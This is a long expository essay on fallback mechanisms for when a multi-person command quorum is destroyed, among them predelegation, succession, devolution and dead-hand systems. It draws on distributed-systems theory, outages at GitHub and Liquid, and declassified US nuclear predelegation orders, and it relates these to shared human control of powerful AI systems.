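# Predelegation, devolution and dead-hand systems as fallbacks when a command quorum is destroyed

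## Why a shared command needs a fallback

Governments sometimes require several people to approve an order that would do great harm if one person gave it wrongly or for private ends. Under such a rule, no order can be given unless several people are alive and in contact with one another. States that fear a sudden attack on their leaders have therefore prepared other ways to issue a valid order. They sign permissions in advance, draw up lists of successors, train reserve staffs in distant places and, in a few cases, build machinery that helps to retaliate after the leaders are dead.

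Suppose seven officials control a weapon, and an order to use it takes effect only when four of them approve. A missile destroys the building where all seven are meeting and kills five of them. The two survivors may agree about what to do, but they cannot supply four approvals. The forces waiting for the order are unharmed, but nobody has the authority to direct them.

In this example, four is the quorum, the minimum number of authorised people who must approve a command before it takes effect. The missile strike is a decapitation, an attack meant to kill or cut off the people entitled to give commands. A decapitation need not kill anyone. Cutting the communication lines between seven officials in seven cities would have the same effect until the lines were restored.

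Two terms from computer science, safety and liveness, describe what the rule protects and what the strike took away. Leslie Lamport introduced them in 1977 for programs that run several processes at once. A safety property means that some "bad thing" does not happen, and a liveness property means that a "good thing" eventually does (Alpern and Schneider, 1985, *Defining Liveness*). For a shared command, safety means that nobody carries out an unauthorised order, and liveness means that the authorised people can still give an order and their forces can still carry it out. Nuclear planners have long had their own version of the pair. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes it as the "always/never" requirement: the forces must always be able to execute a president's launch order, and no weapon may ever launch or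 detonate by accident or without presidential authority.

Under the formal definitions, a safety violation happens at an identifiable moment and cannot be repaired, but a liveness requirement that has not yet been met may still be met later. By that standard, a quorum that takes a week to reassemble has not failed. But wartime decisions can have short deadlines. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, cites estimates that a president under missile attack would have less than ten minutes to absorb the warning, review the options and decide. When a late order is worthless, even a short interruption in command is a failure, and most of the pressure for a fallback comes from this risk.

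A larger quorum makes it harder for conspirators to act, but it also makes it more likely that an attack will leave too few survivors to act. The cryptographer Adi Shamir showed in *How to Share a Secret* (1979) how to divide a key among several people so that, for example, any four of seven can rebuild it while any three learn nothing. Such a group can lose three pieces and still act, and even then three traitors among the remaining four cannot act without the fourth. If five members die, however, the two survivors cannot act. A quorum of two would let them, but it would also let any two conspirators act on an ordinary day.

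### Four fallbacks

A fallback is a second route to a valid command that opens when the normal one has failed. The condition that opens it is its trigger, and the person, group or machine that may then act is the fallback holder. Spare equipment differs from a fallback because it only gives the same decision-maker another way to send an order. For example, the United States keeps airborne command posts that can pass on a president's order after an attack on the centres on the ground, but they do not help if everyone entitled to decide is dead.

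Predelegation gives subordinates authority in advance to act under stated conditions without a new order. The seven officials could have signed a paper that allowed a regional commander to use the weapon if an attack had begun and she could not reach them. She would have held the authority from the day they signed but could have used it only when those conditions were met, and she would still have had to decide whether to do so. President Eisenhower gave American commanders authority of this kind in the 1950s. *Presidents and the 'Nuclear Football'* (Burr, 2025) describes the instructions as meant for the case in which a nuclear attack had killed both the president and the vice president. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) gives a wider condition, a major attack with no time or no means to communicate with the president, which could be met while the president was still alive. Such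 orders also vary in how much they leave to the subordinate. According to Knight-Boyle, American standing orders until 1968 included an automatic "full nuclear response" if the president died or disappeared during an attack.

Succession passes an office and its powers to the next person on a fixed list, but only when the previous holder dies, resigns or cannot serve. The successor receives the whole office rather than a single permission. The *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024), the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's rulebook for other federal agencies, directs them to list at least three successor positions for each leadership post. It also calls for larger departments to include someone who works far from the head of the organisation. If each of the seven officials had had a successor in another city, succession could have refilled the quorum and kept the rule of four intact. It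 would have failed if all seven lists led to the same few survivors and the law let one person fill several seats.

Devolution moves an organisation's work as well as its authority. FEMA defines it as the transfer of "statutory authority and responsibility" from the primary operating staff to other staff, who take over command or essential functions at another location. An agency may hand over everything or only selected functions, and may divide them among several sites. Because the reserve staff are already at their posts, the transfer can be almost immediate. In the example, a trained second group in a distant city would take over the officials' task while the seven offices stood empty. People would still decide, but the number who must agree depends on the plan, and the definition of devolution does not require the reserve group to keep the old quorum.

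A dead-hand system is machinery that enables or carries out retaliation after the leadership has been destroyed. The Soviet Union's Perimeter is the best-known example. In a fully automatic design, sensors detect the attack and the loss of contact, and the machine launches without giving anyone authority over the decision. In a partly automatic design, the machine only unlocks the weapons or passes permission to a small crew, and the crew makes the final decision. The human's place in the sequence is therefore critical. Cortino and Murphy note that no legal framework obliges nuclear-armed states to keep a human in the loop, although Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

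### What to ask of a fallback

The labels settle little by themselves. A predelegation to one officer and a devolution to a reserve council of seven are both fallbacks, and they distribute power very differently. Four questions bring the differences out:

1. What triggers the fallback?
2. Who judges whether the trigger has occurred?
3. How many people must then agree before a command takes effect?
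4. How does authority return to the normal command?

A training exercise for American civil servants shows how the answers can be hard to tell apart. In FEMA's *Devolution Planning and Operations Introduction*, written for an earlier version of the directive, television news reports a massive explosion near an agency's headquarters. The agency's other offices cannot reach the leadership, and nobody knows what has happened to the employees. The acting successor then activates the reserve site and takes over as leader.

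The trigger in the exercise is a news report and unanswered calls. FEMA distinguishes active triggers, where leaders decide to activate a plan, from passive ones, where leaders are unavailable and staff act because preset criteria have been met. A passive trigger is necessary after a real decapitation, but it relies on a lack of evidence that the leaders are still available. The leaders in the exercise might be alive in a basement with no phone signal.

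In the exercise, the person who decides whether the trigger has been met also gains authority from it, and no second person has to agree. This is sensible for an agency that pays pensions, because a mistaken takeover causes some confusion and a day of duplicated work, while a missed one leaves people unpaid. The arrangement looks worse when the authority is control of a weapon. An official who would inherit that control has a reason to assume that silence from superiors means they are dead, and an ambitious official has a reason to cause that silence.

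Recall, the return of fallback authority to the normal command, is easier to plan than to carry out after a decapitation. FEMA requires written delegations to state the circumstances in which they end, and devolution plans to specify how and when control passes to the reserve site and back. But the order that ends the fallback may have to travel over the same links whose failure triggered it, and until it arrives, two sets of people may each believe they are in command. Recall also applies only to authority that the holder has not yet used. Knight-Boyle points out that crews cannot disarm or call back a ballistic missile once they have fired it.

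### Fail-safe and fail-deadly

A locomotive driver keeps a hand on a sprung handle or a foot on a pedal. If the driver collapses and the pressure stops, the dead man's switch cuts the power and applies the brakes. This is a fail-safe system, meaning that it stops when command is lost. Its designers had to decide how to interpret a loss of pressure, and they chose the interpretation that does little harm when it is wrong. If a healthy driver's hand slips, the train stops unnecessarily and the passengers arrive late.

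Unlike a train that stops when a signal is lost, a retaliatory force can be built to be fail-deadly, meaning that it becomes able to strike when command is lost. Its weapons stay locked as long as signals from the leadership keep arriving. When the signals stop and sensors detect explosions, the weapons unlock, or a distant commander gains the right to fire them.

Countries build dead-hand systems for deterrence. If killing a few leaders would paralyse a country's forces, an enemy has a strong motive to kill them first, early in a crisis. A force that can strike without its leaders removes that motive, provided the enemy knows about it. The danger is that leaders who are alive but out of contact may be presumed dead, which moves the system towards a launch, whereas the same mistake by a locomotive's dead-man's switch only delays the train.

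A train's dead man's pedal and a retaliatory force's fallback both depend on how accurately a signal shows whether the people in charge can still act. The pedal detects only pressure, which an unconscious driver can still apply. In the 2003 Waterfall rail disaster south of Sydney, the driver died of a heart attack at the controls and the weight of his body held the pedal down, so the train kept running. Many railways now use a device that also requires the driver to respond at intervals. A retaliatory force faces the opposite error, because a broken cable can make its leaders look dead when they are alive and agree that nobody should fire.

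A quorum with no fallback is fail-safe in this sense, because nothing happens without four approvals. Adding a fallback that can use force makes it at least partly fail-deadly. A fallback with narrower powers need not have this effect. For example, a reserve group might be allowed only to keep a weapon locked or a system switched off.

### The question, and how far nuclear history can answer it

The same choice arises for powerful AI systems that governments control. A leader who wants to misuse an army or a police force needs many people to obey, and any of them may refuse. If AI systems do the work of those people, whoever commands the systems needs far fewer people to cooperate. Requiring several officials to approve the most dangerous commands would restore some of the opportunities to refuse. But the death or isolation of that small group could disable the systems, so governments would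 want fallbacks.

A fallback risks giving one person back the control that the quorum removed. Shamir describes a variant of his scheme in which three pieces unlock a company's signature and the president holds all three, so the president can sign alone while other executives need partners. A fallback can have the same effect if four people must normally agree but one is enough during an attack, or during something that somebody has made to look like an attack.

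Most of the evidence about fallbacks comes from nuclear weapons, but the United States' nuclear command is not a quorum, because the president alone decides. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president needs no concurrence from military leaders or Congress, and neither can overrule the order. Carrying out the order does take several people acting together, but the president has already settled its merits. Knight-Boyle describes how five two-officer crews together control a squadron of fifty land-based missiles and "vote" by turning their keys at the same moment. Two crews' votes are enough, so the missiles would still fly if the other six officers refused.

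Nuclear predelegation also posed the opposite problem from the proposals for AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* lists sole presidential authority among the measures meant to stop rogue commanders from launching without authorisation. Predelegation weakened that safeguard by spreading the power to act among several commanders. A quorum starts with a group, and the worry is that the fallback shrinks it to one person. The nuclear record therefore offers direct evidence of how governments chose triggers, who judged whether they had been met and whether authority was returned afterwards, but only indirect evidence of whether a group's control survives its own fallback.

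## What theory says about a quorum that has lost its members

Computer science has a closer model of the seven officials than nuclear history does. Companies keep copies of important data on several computers, which must agree on every change so that the copies stay the same. Under a common rule, a change takes effect only when more than half of the computers accept it. Because any computer or cable can fail, researchers have had to work out what the remaining computers can safely do.

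### Dead or merely silent

Suppose one of the seven officials stops answering. The other six cannot tell whether she has died or her reply is late. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) analyses this uncertainty in a group of computers that must all settle on the same answer, 0 or 1. Most of its assumptions are generous: every message arrives exactly once, no computer sends false information, and at most one computer dies. But the death comes without notice, a message can take any length of time, and the computers have no synchronised clocks that would let them stop waiting. The paper proves that no procedure can guarantee that the group ever decides under these conditions.

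The proof depends on undecided positions, from which either answer could still result. The possible starting positions can be arranged in a sequence, from the one where every member favours 0 to the one where every member favours 1, with one member's preference changing at each step. If every position led to a fixed answer, two neighbouring positions would lead to different answers despite differing in only one member's preference. But that member might die before sending any message. The others would then see the same thing in both positions and reach the same answer, so at least one of the two must be undecided. Fischer and colleagues then showed that from any undecided position, some order of events delivers the oldest waiting message and still leaves the group undecided. If that step repeats forever, the group never decides, even though no member dies. This can happen because the group's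 procedure has to allow for a death that it could not recognise.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that the group will reach a decision, but it doesn't show that groups usually fail. The paper that proves it concludes that practical systems need more realistic assumptions about timing or a weaker requirement, such as reaching a decision with probability 1. It also shows that if all the deaths happen before deliberation starts and more than half of the members are alive, the survivors can always decide, even though nobody knows at the outset who is dead. An attack that ends before the officials begin to confer is therefore easier to handle than one that keeps killing them while they talk.

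Real systems use clocks to judge whether a member has failed. Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), studied what a group can achieve when its failure detector makes mistakes. In their example, each computer regularly sends a message to show that it is alive. If the others don't hear from a computer before a timer runs out, they add it to a list of suspects. If a message from it arrives later, they take the computer off the list and wait longer next time. Chandra and Toueg proved that such a group can reach agreement if more than half of its members stay alive and at least one live member goes unsuspected by everyone for long enough for the group to finish. When the detector performs worse than that, the group may stall, but it never reaches two different decisions, because any two majorities share at least one member.

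The trigger of a fallback has to meet a higher standard than ordinary agreement does. Chandra and Toueg studied a closely related problem, in which one member must send a message and all the others must end up with either that message or a notice that the sender has failed, with the notice allowed only if the sender has in fact failed. They showed that the error-prone detectors that are good enough for ordinary agreement cannot solve this problem, even if at most one member ever crashes. A perfect detector, which catches every crash and never reports a false one, can solve it. Timers can provide such a detector when there is a known limit on how late a message can be, but an attack on communications removes that limit.

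Unlike the computers in these models, people can send someone to look at the bombed building, although a president with less than ten minutes to decide has no time for that. Sensors such as those attributed to Perimeter may quickly detect that bombs have gone off, but they cannot show who survived.

### One cut cable, two commands

Suppose the designers want the seven officials to remain able to act after any four have died. Any three must then be able to decide alone. Four work in the capital and three in a distant bunker. If a strike kills the four, the three hear nothing from the capital and order retaliation. If the three die instead, the four hear nothing from the bunker and order the forces to hold fire. Now suppose nobody has died, but somebody has cut the cable between the two sites. Each group sees exactly what it would have seen if the other were dead, so the bunker orders an attack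 and the capital forbids it.

Chandra and Toueg proved that no procedure can avoid this result if it must survive the loss of half or more of its members and relies on a detector that becomes accurate only eventually. Waiting longer does not help, because the cable can stay cut even longer. Under the original rule of four, the three in the bunker could not act, so there would be only one command. Any fallback that lets a minority act solely because the others are silent removes that protection.

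A small version of this happened in October 2018 at GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), maintenance work cut the link to its main data centre on the American East Coast for 43 seconds. Control software at other sites formed a quorum and switched control to the West Coast databases. When the link returned, the eastern databases held a few seconds of changes that had never reached the west, including 954 in one of the busiest groups of databases. The western databases were already accepting new changes, so engineers could not safely switch back. By the time they understood the problem, the western databases had been accepting changes for nearly 40 minutes. Service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes.

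The software that made the switch had a majority and correctly detected that it could not reach the main site, but a 43-second silence was not a good reason to transfer control across the country. GitHub's engineers planned to prevent the software from doing so again. They could also stop some services and reconcile the two sets of records by hand, but nobody can do that with two contradictory orders to fire.

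One way to prevent rival commands is to remove any member presumed dead, even if the presumption is wrong. Isis, an early toolkit for building reliable systems, expelled any computer that its detector wrongly declared dead, forcing it to behave as if it had crashed. Chandra and Toueg point out that such a system needs long waiting times, more than ten seconds in the Isis version of the time, because every false alarm removes a healthy member. Applied to the officials, the method would strip anyone presumed dead of all authority, even if she was found alive an hour later. It would work only if the forces knew of the change and refused her orders.

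Authority that expires on a set date can end without a recall message. Lamport's *The Part-Time Parliament* (1998) presents a procedure for agreement as the lost constitution of an imaginary Greek island. The island's parliament replaces its cheese inspector, but the old one does not hear of the decision, and for a time two inspectors issue conflicting rulings. The parliament then switches to fixed terms, which end whether or not a message gets through. Because the islanders can tell the time only to within 15 minutes, each new inspector waits that long before starting work. Fallback authority could expire in the same way, which would deal with part of the recall problem. But if it expired before the normal command was working again, nobody would be in charge.

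### Losing members slowly and losing them at once

A quorum can shrink as its members disappear. *Dynamic Voting Algorithms for Maintaining the Consistency of a Replicated Database* (Jajodia and Mutchler, 1990) proposes a rule under which a change needs more than half of the copies that took part in the latest change, instead of more than half of all the copies that ever existed. Each successful change therefore resets the number needed for the next one. The table applies this rule to the seven officials.

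| Event | Survivors | Approvals needed at that moment | Can the survivors act? | Approvals needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two die | 5 | 4 | Yes | 3 |
| Two more die | 3 | 3 | Yes | 2 |
| One more dies | 2 | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Five die at once | 2 | 4 | No | 4 |

In both of the last two rows, five people are dead and two are alive. After the gradual losses, the pair can act because a valid quorum approved every reduction. After the sudden loss, as in a decapitation, no valid quorum exists to approve anything. Succession resembles the gradual case because the organisation absorbs each loss while it can still function, although succession refills the empty seat and dynamic voting removes it.

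Whether losses count as sudden depends on how often the group acts. Under Jajodia and Mutchler's rule, the quorum changes only when the members complete an update together. If five officials died during a year in which the council never met, the two survivors would be as powerless as if all five had died at once. A council that expects to meet only in a crisis would need regular roll-calls to benefit from the rule.

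The rule also concentrates power. Jajodia and Mutchler add a tie-breaker, a designated member whose side prevails when a group splits exactly in half. The quorum can then fall to one, in principle even for a file with 100 copies. In their example, the group shrinks from five sites to three, then to two, and then to a single site, C, which can go on making changes alone. If C then fails and the other four sites reconnect, they are blocked, although a fixed majority rule would have let four out of five act.

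Jajodia and Mutchler proved that, with at least four sites failing at random, the version with the tie-breaker is available more often than any fixed voting scheme. But they excluded malicious failures. Someone who controlled the links between the seven officials could cut off two of them, wait for the rest to reset the quorum, then cut off two more. Every reset would be valid, and the last official connected could be the saboteur's ally.

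Some ordinary software offers this kind of shrinking quorum. Corosync, a program that keeps a group of servers working together, has a fixed quorum by default, so a group of eight stops when a fourth server fails. Its *votequorum* manual describes an optional setting called "last man standing" that lets the group shrink from eight to five, then three, then two. After each round of losses, the software waits ten seconds by default before recalculating the quorum, and the group still stops if four of the eight fail within that window. The group can shrink to a single server only if an administrator also turns on a separate tie-breaking setting.

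According to the manual, the option must be combined with a setting that keeps a newly started group idle until all its members have been in contact at the same time at least once. Without that setting, five of the eight members could start first, form a quorum and shut out the three still starting up.

### Repairing a quorum from outside

Once a quorum is lost, its own rules cannot restore it. Lamport's "The Part-Time Parliament" describes an island where a decree meant to honour drowned sailors mistakenly names them as the only members of parliament, because of a scribe's error. No further decree can pass, even one to correct the mistake, and a general uses the confusion to stage a coup. The story is humorous, but operators of real databases can face the same deadlock, and they too resolve it by bringing in someone from outside.

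The database etcd stores the settings that many large computer systems depend on. According to etcd's *Disaster recovery* guide, a group of N members survives the permanent loss of up to (N−1)/2 of them, so a group of seven can lose three. If more are lost, the group stops accepting changes. An administrator can then build a new group from a saved copy of the data. The restored members receive new identities, which keeps them from joining the old group by accident. The administrator can also force a new cluster, which keeps the existing data and overwrites the list of members. The developers strongly discourage this because the new cluster will crash if members of the old group are still alive.

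OKD, an open-source platform that runs applications on top of etcd, includes a script with which an administrator can rebuild the group from one surviving machine without a backup. Its manual first tells the administrator to shut down etcd on enough of the other machines that they cannot form a quorum (two in a group of three, three in a group of four or five). It warns that the chosen machine may lack the latest data. Restoring an older saved copy is more disruptive, and the manual calls it a last resort because programs that still have a record of the lost changes will encounter a "conflicting, parallel history".

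Both procedures rely on an administrator with authority over the quorum, who judges that the group has failed for good, chooses which surviving member to rebuild from and shuts down any that could compete with it. This makes sense for a company's database, because the owner can check what happened and dismiss the administrator. A government's highest command has no such owner, and a person who could rebuild it alone would have more power than any of its members.

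Ethereum, a public record of digital payments kept by thousands of independent operators, restores a lost quorum automatically. Its operators, called validators, deposit money, and their votes are weighted by the size of their deposits. A block of payments becomes final when validators with two thirds of the total deposits approve it. If validators with more than a third of the deposits stop voting, the inactivity leak gradually shrinks their deposits until those still voting hold two thirds of what remains. *Part 2* of eth2book, a technical guide to Ethereum, explains that the inactivity leak is meant for catastrophes on the scale of a third world war.

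Unlike dynamic voting, the leak can recover from a sudden loss, because no existing quorum has to approve the reset. But if a network failure splits the validators into two live groups, each group sees the other as absent, and each can eventually finalise its own version of the record. *Inactivity Leak unveiled*, a summary of the first theoretical analysis of the mechanism, concludes that it favours liveness at the expense of safety. The full analysis, *Byzantine Attacks Exploiting Penalties in Ethereum PoS* (2024), found that dishonest validators can make two conflicting versions final sooner. The leak first operated in May 2023. It is slow, which gives people time to repair the network before a split becomes permanent, but a command that must answer a missile attack could not wait that long.

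### The weakest path

How far a fallback weakens a quorum can be estimated by counting people. Let m be the number who must approve a command in normal times. Let f be the number whom a conspirator would have to corrupt to make the trigger appear to have been met, and k the number who must then act. The conspirator can corrupt the quorum, which takes m people, or fake the trigger and use the fallback, which takes f + k. Misuse therefore requires the smaller of the two:

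**min(m, f + k)**

This weakest-path rule simplifies a good deal, but it illustrates which part of a design provides the protection. The table gives results for a quorum of four.

| Fallback | f | k | People needed for misuse in normal times | People needed after a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One successor who also judges the trigger | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three separate attesters, then one successor | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
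| A reserve group of four that judges the trigger itself | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Even without an attack, the first design reduces a four-person control to one person, because the successor only has to announce that the others are dead. In the second, three other people must confirm the attack before she can act, so the fallback is no easier to abuse than the quorum. But after a real attack, the attesters truthfully confirm it, f falls to 0, and the successor can act alone. At that point only a larger k protects against misuse, which the third design provides with its reserve group.

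If all three attesters must confirm the attack and one of them has been killed, the fallback cannot be used. Requiring only two of the three confirmations solves that problem but lowers f to 2 and the total to three people. Requiring three confirmations from five attesters would bring the total back to four and still work after two attesters had died.

When silence alone triggers the fallback, a stricter quorum can make it easier for members to set it off falsely by refusing to answer. If m of n members must approve, n − m + 1 silent members are enough to stop the group from acting. With four of seven, that takes four people, the same number needed to misuse the quorum directly. With six of seven, it takes only two, so two silent members and one successor could bypass a rule meant to require six people.

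Liquid, a payment network linked to Bitcoin, has a fallback of this kind. Moving the bitcoin it holds normally takes signatures from 11 of its 15 operators. Blockstream's *How does the Liquid Federation's multisig work?* explains that the network also has three emergency keys in case too many operators lose theirs. Timers keep these keys locked, and the operators regularly reset the timers by moving the money. After seven days without activity, the first funds are available to the emergency keys, and after 28 days all of them are. Two of the three keys are enough to move the money. Under these rules, five operators could stop the network and two emergency keyholders could then take the money, so a theft would need seven people instead of eleven. The seven-day delay gives the honest operators time to respond.

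In June 2020, a bug opened the fallback while the network was working normally. Back (2020), in *Patching the Liquid Timelock Issue*, reported that mismatched settings had let some timers run out before the operators reset them, which left 870 bitcoin within reach of the emergency keys for 40 minutes. CoinDesk reported an estimate of about an hour from James Prestwich, the developer who discovered the lapse. Nobody used the keys, but during that time f was 0 and two keys could have moved bitcoin that normally took eleven keys to move.

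A fallback can also require more people than the normal path. The internet's address system depends on a master signing key, and IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy v3.8* requires three of seven officers from separate outside organisations to activate it. According to btw.media, recovering certain backup material takes five of seven people holding shares of a recovery key. Since five is more than three, the recovery route can never be the weakest path, whatever happens to the trigger. But recovery fails if three shareholders are lost. That may be acceptable for a key used in planned ceremonies, but it would be a serious weakness in a command that has to work minutes after an attack.

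The weakest-path rule assumes that the people it counts are separate and independent. If the successor is also one of the three attesters, corrupting three people is enough, because the sum counts her twice. Blockstream holds all of Liquid's emergency keys, so pressure on one company might yield both signatures. Coercion has a similar effect, since an official who can threaten the families of four colleagues may need no willing accomplices. A saboteur can fake silence by cutting a cable, without corrupting anyone.

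A fault in shared equipment can also defeat a quorum requirement. In September 2026, hackers withdrew about 4,000 bitcoin, worth roughly $320 million, from the Liquid network. Blockstream's *Liquid Security Incident* (2026) reported that no key had been compromised. Narula (2026) explains that a software bug had allowed the creation of about 4,000 of the network's own tokens, which holders can exchange for bitcoin. The signing machines otherwise worked as intended, but eleven signatures gave no protection because every signer relied on the same faulty check.

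The rule instead overstates how easy misuse is when it doesn't count the people who carry out an order. Crews or soldiers can refuse a lone successor's order, unless AI systems have taken over their work.

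## Declassified orders: predelegation in the United States and Britain

Before 1956, only the president could authorise the use of an American nuclear weapon, so the command had a quorum of one. Over the next four years, President Eisenhower secretly gave senior officers permission to act without him in certain emergencies. His successors kept the orders in force, and enough of the text is now public to show what activated the authority, who decided whether an emergency existed, and when the authority was to end.

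### From air defence to retaliation

The first proposal concerned bombers. In 1954 Eisenhower asked James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study how technology could protect the country from surprise attack. Killian's panel reported in February 1955. The National Security Archive, a research institute that obtains and publishes secret government records, included extracts from the report in *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010).

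The panel wanted nuclear warheads to become the main armament of American air defence, and it asked for "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads". Defenders had to hit bombers as soon as warning systems identified them, far from their targets, which left too little time to reach the president and get an answer. The panel also expected little harm on the ground, because the warheads were fairly small and would explode at high altitude. It estimated that firing all of them would release about as much explosive energy as one strategic bomb.

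Eisenhower approved a secret air-defence order on 18 April 1956. Its substance became public in September 1957, when General Earle Partridge, the head of the Continental Air Defense Command, told *U.S. News and World Report* that his forces could use any weapon they had against hostile aircraft without asking anyone. He added that officers would probably be "on the phone talking to people when the thing went off". The remark drew little attention until the *New York Times* reported it a year later, and the Pentagon then tightened its ban on discussing the subject. The order covered anti-aircraft weapons, which, according to the historian Christopher Bright, made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal in 1961.

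A wider permission was already in draft by February 1957. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (Wellerstein, 2020) describes the draft, which let a commander act if he could not obtain a decision from the president or if he judged there was no time for one. The second condition is much looser, because an officer with a working telephone can still decide that a call would take too long. The draft ruled out nuclear weapons against minor attacks, limited their size and number to what was necessary, and required an immediate report to the president.

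Eisenhower approved the final authorisation on 22 May 1957. It covered attacks on the United States by sea as well as by air, attacks on American forces abroad, and a nuclear attack on the American mainland. But it had no effect until the Defense Department had written detailed instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and the president had approved them.

In September 1958 James Lay, executive secretary of the National Security Council, reviewed a draft of those instructions in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*. The draft defined an attack as a "major hostile assault" that immediately threatened the country or its major forces, but one of its examples was a single submerged submarine trying to enter a major American port. The draft also let a commander assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack was Soviet or Chinese. Lay asked whether it might instead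 belong to a Middle Eastern country during a war in that region. He also noted that a clause on defence allowed nuclear strikes on attacking forces inside Soviet-bloc territory, and wrote that this could amount to retaliation if long-range weapons were used.

Eisenhower took a close interest in the wording. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes a June 1958 meeting at which he objected that giving the authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", but accepted that a fast response might require "greater delegation". His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that allies would learn of the orders and restrict American nuclear weapons or even try to expel American forces. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the orders, and each would have to certify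 that he had shown them to nobody else.

According to Burr's *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (2020), he approved the instructions in January 1959, and revisions continued until May 1960. Around December 1959, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, prepared separate versions for individual commanders.

### What the instructions allowed

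A congressional study, *Authority to order the use of nuclear weapons*, concluded that the president's authority comes from his constitutional role as commander in chief and that he may delegate it to subordinate officers. Eisenhower gave it to the heads of the Strategic Air Command, the European Command and the Atlantic Command, among others. The National Security Archive (2001) adds that the secretary of defence could also order retaliation if he could not reach the president or a successor.

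The Archive's accounts mention no requirement that two commanders agree. Under the weakest-path rule, misuse therefore still took only one person, but by 1960 that person could be the president or any of several officers.

The clearest outline of those conditions is the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964), which national security adviser McGeorge Bundy wrote for President Johnson. Johnson had renewed the instructions six months earlier and understood them to be "basically the same" as Eisenhower's.

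| Emergency | Must the commander first try to reach the president? | Permitted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US from air or space | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
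| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Yes, with every effort consistent with preserving his command | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |
| Nuclear attack on the US, in retaliation | Yes, with every effort | The Soviet Union |

Bundy told Johnson that commanders had much more freedom to use nuclear weapons in defending against bombers and submarines. He explained that Eisenhower had believed using the weapons was "a very much less serious matter" when they would hit only military forces. For this reason, an officer facing incoming bombers could act without calling Washington, while one facing an invasion of West Germany had to try to call first.

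The permission to defend forces abroad was the one most likely to turn a limited war into a nuclear one. Burr notes that Eisenhower's instructions did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on those forces. If Soviet-led armies had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons alone, the commander in Europe could have responded with nuclear weapons. The attackers had to be trying to put a major force out of action, so a border skirmish would not have qualified.

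By 1964, at least, the commander also could not strike Soviet territory in reply. The National Security Archive argues that presidents wanted this limit so that a clash over Berlin, for example, would not automatically set off a major nuclear war. It adds that nobody knew whether the Soviet Union would have cooperated in keeping a nuclear war limited.

Retaliation against the Soviet homeland required more evidence. The order to the bomber and missile force is available, with large gaps, in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. The order was based on the assumption that the president would know about as much as the Defense Department about an attack and would normally order the retaliation himself. The commander could order it if a nuclear attack had "in fact occurred", as confirmed by procedures the president had approved, and he could not communicate with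 the Joint Chiefs. Each commander also had to make sure he did not assume the authority "through accident or misinformation".

The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* contains a less demanding test. The commander had to identify every possible means of communication in advance and, in an emergency, use them to find out whether an attack had occurred. If he established that "communications are impossible", he could assume there had been an attack. One cut cable is unlikely to mislead an officer who has tried a dozen separate channels. But the test measures only contact, so sabotage or an accident that silenced every channel would also meet it.

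Eisenhower had wanted a firmer standard than the one in the order to the Atlantic commander, which came close to allowing silence to count as knowledge of an attack. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), he insisted on making it "very clear that an authorizing commander knew in fact" that a nuclear attack on the American mainland had taken place.

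Eisenhower also tried to limit how far down the chain of command the authority could pass. His 1957 authorisation had allowed it to reach the commanders of numbered field armies, fleets and air forces, but no lower. The National Security Archive reports that in December 1958 he was concerned that it should not pass to officers such as the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe without specific presidential approval. The Seventh Army was a numbered field army, so he was tightening the limit he had set the year before.

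Officers much further down the chain of command may have believed that they had such authority. In 1977 Daniel Ellsberg, who had questioned commanders on field trips for the White House and the Defense Department, described a major at Kunsan in South Korea. According to the newspaper report *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*, the major had 12 planes in 1960, each carrying a 1.1-megaton bomb, and felt that he could order them to attack targets in Russia and China. This is Ellsberg's recollection of what the major believed, and the 1957 limit excluded anyone so junior. Still, an officer who wrongly thinks he has authority can act on that belief, and the major could not have discovered his mistake by reading the order, because only six or seven commanders had access to it.

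The authority lasted only until the commander could communicate with the president or the person acting for him, and it then ended without a cancellation order. The Atlantic commander also had to warn his manned retaliatory forces that they might be recalled before they reached their targets. This gave a president who regained contact a chance to reverse a mistaken decision, if the weapons were on bombers that could still receive messages.

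### Eisenhower's case and Bundy's warning

Eisenhower feared that an attack would destroy communications or leave no time to use them, and he did not want American forces to stand idle for lack of an order. Burr adds that Eisenhower had great confidence in his commanders and thought Soviet leaders unlikely to make decisions that would destroy their own country. If he was right about both, the predelegated authority would almost never be needed, and any officer who did need it would be reliable.

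Eisenhower still worried about what loose language might encourage, and in November 1959 he wrote to Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defence, about the danger of "giving license" to the Pentagon and its commanders. He asked Gates to meet the commanders and make sure that they were of "one mind" about the "letter and spirit" of the instructions. These precautions relied on the judgement of particular men, but the instructions remained in force after Eisenhower and the officers he trusted had left their posts.

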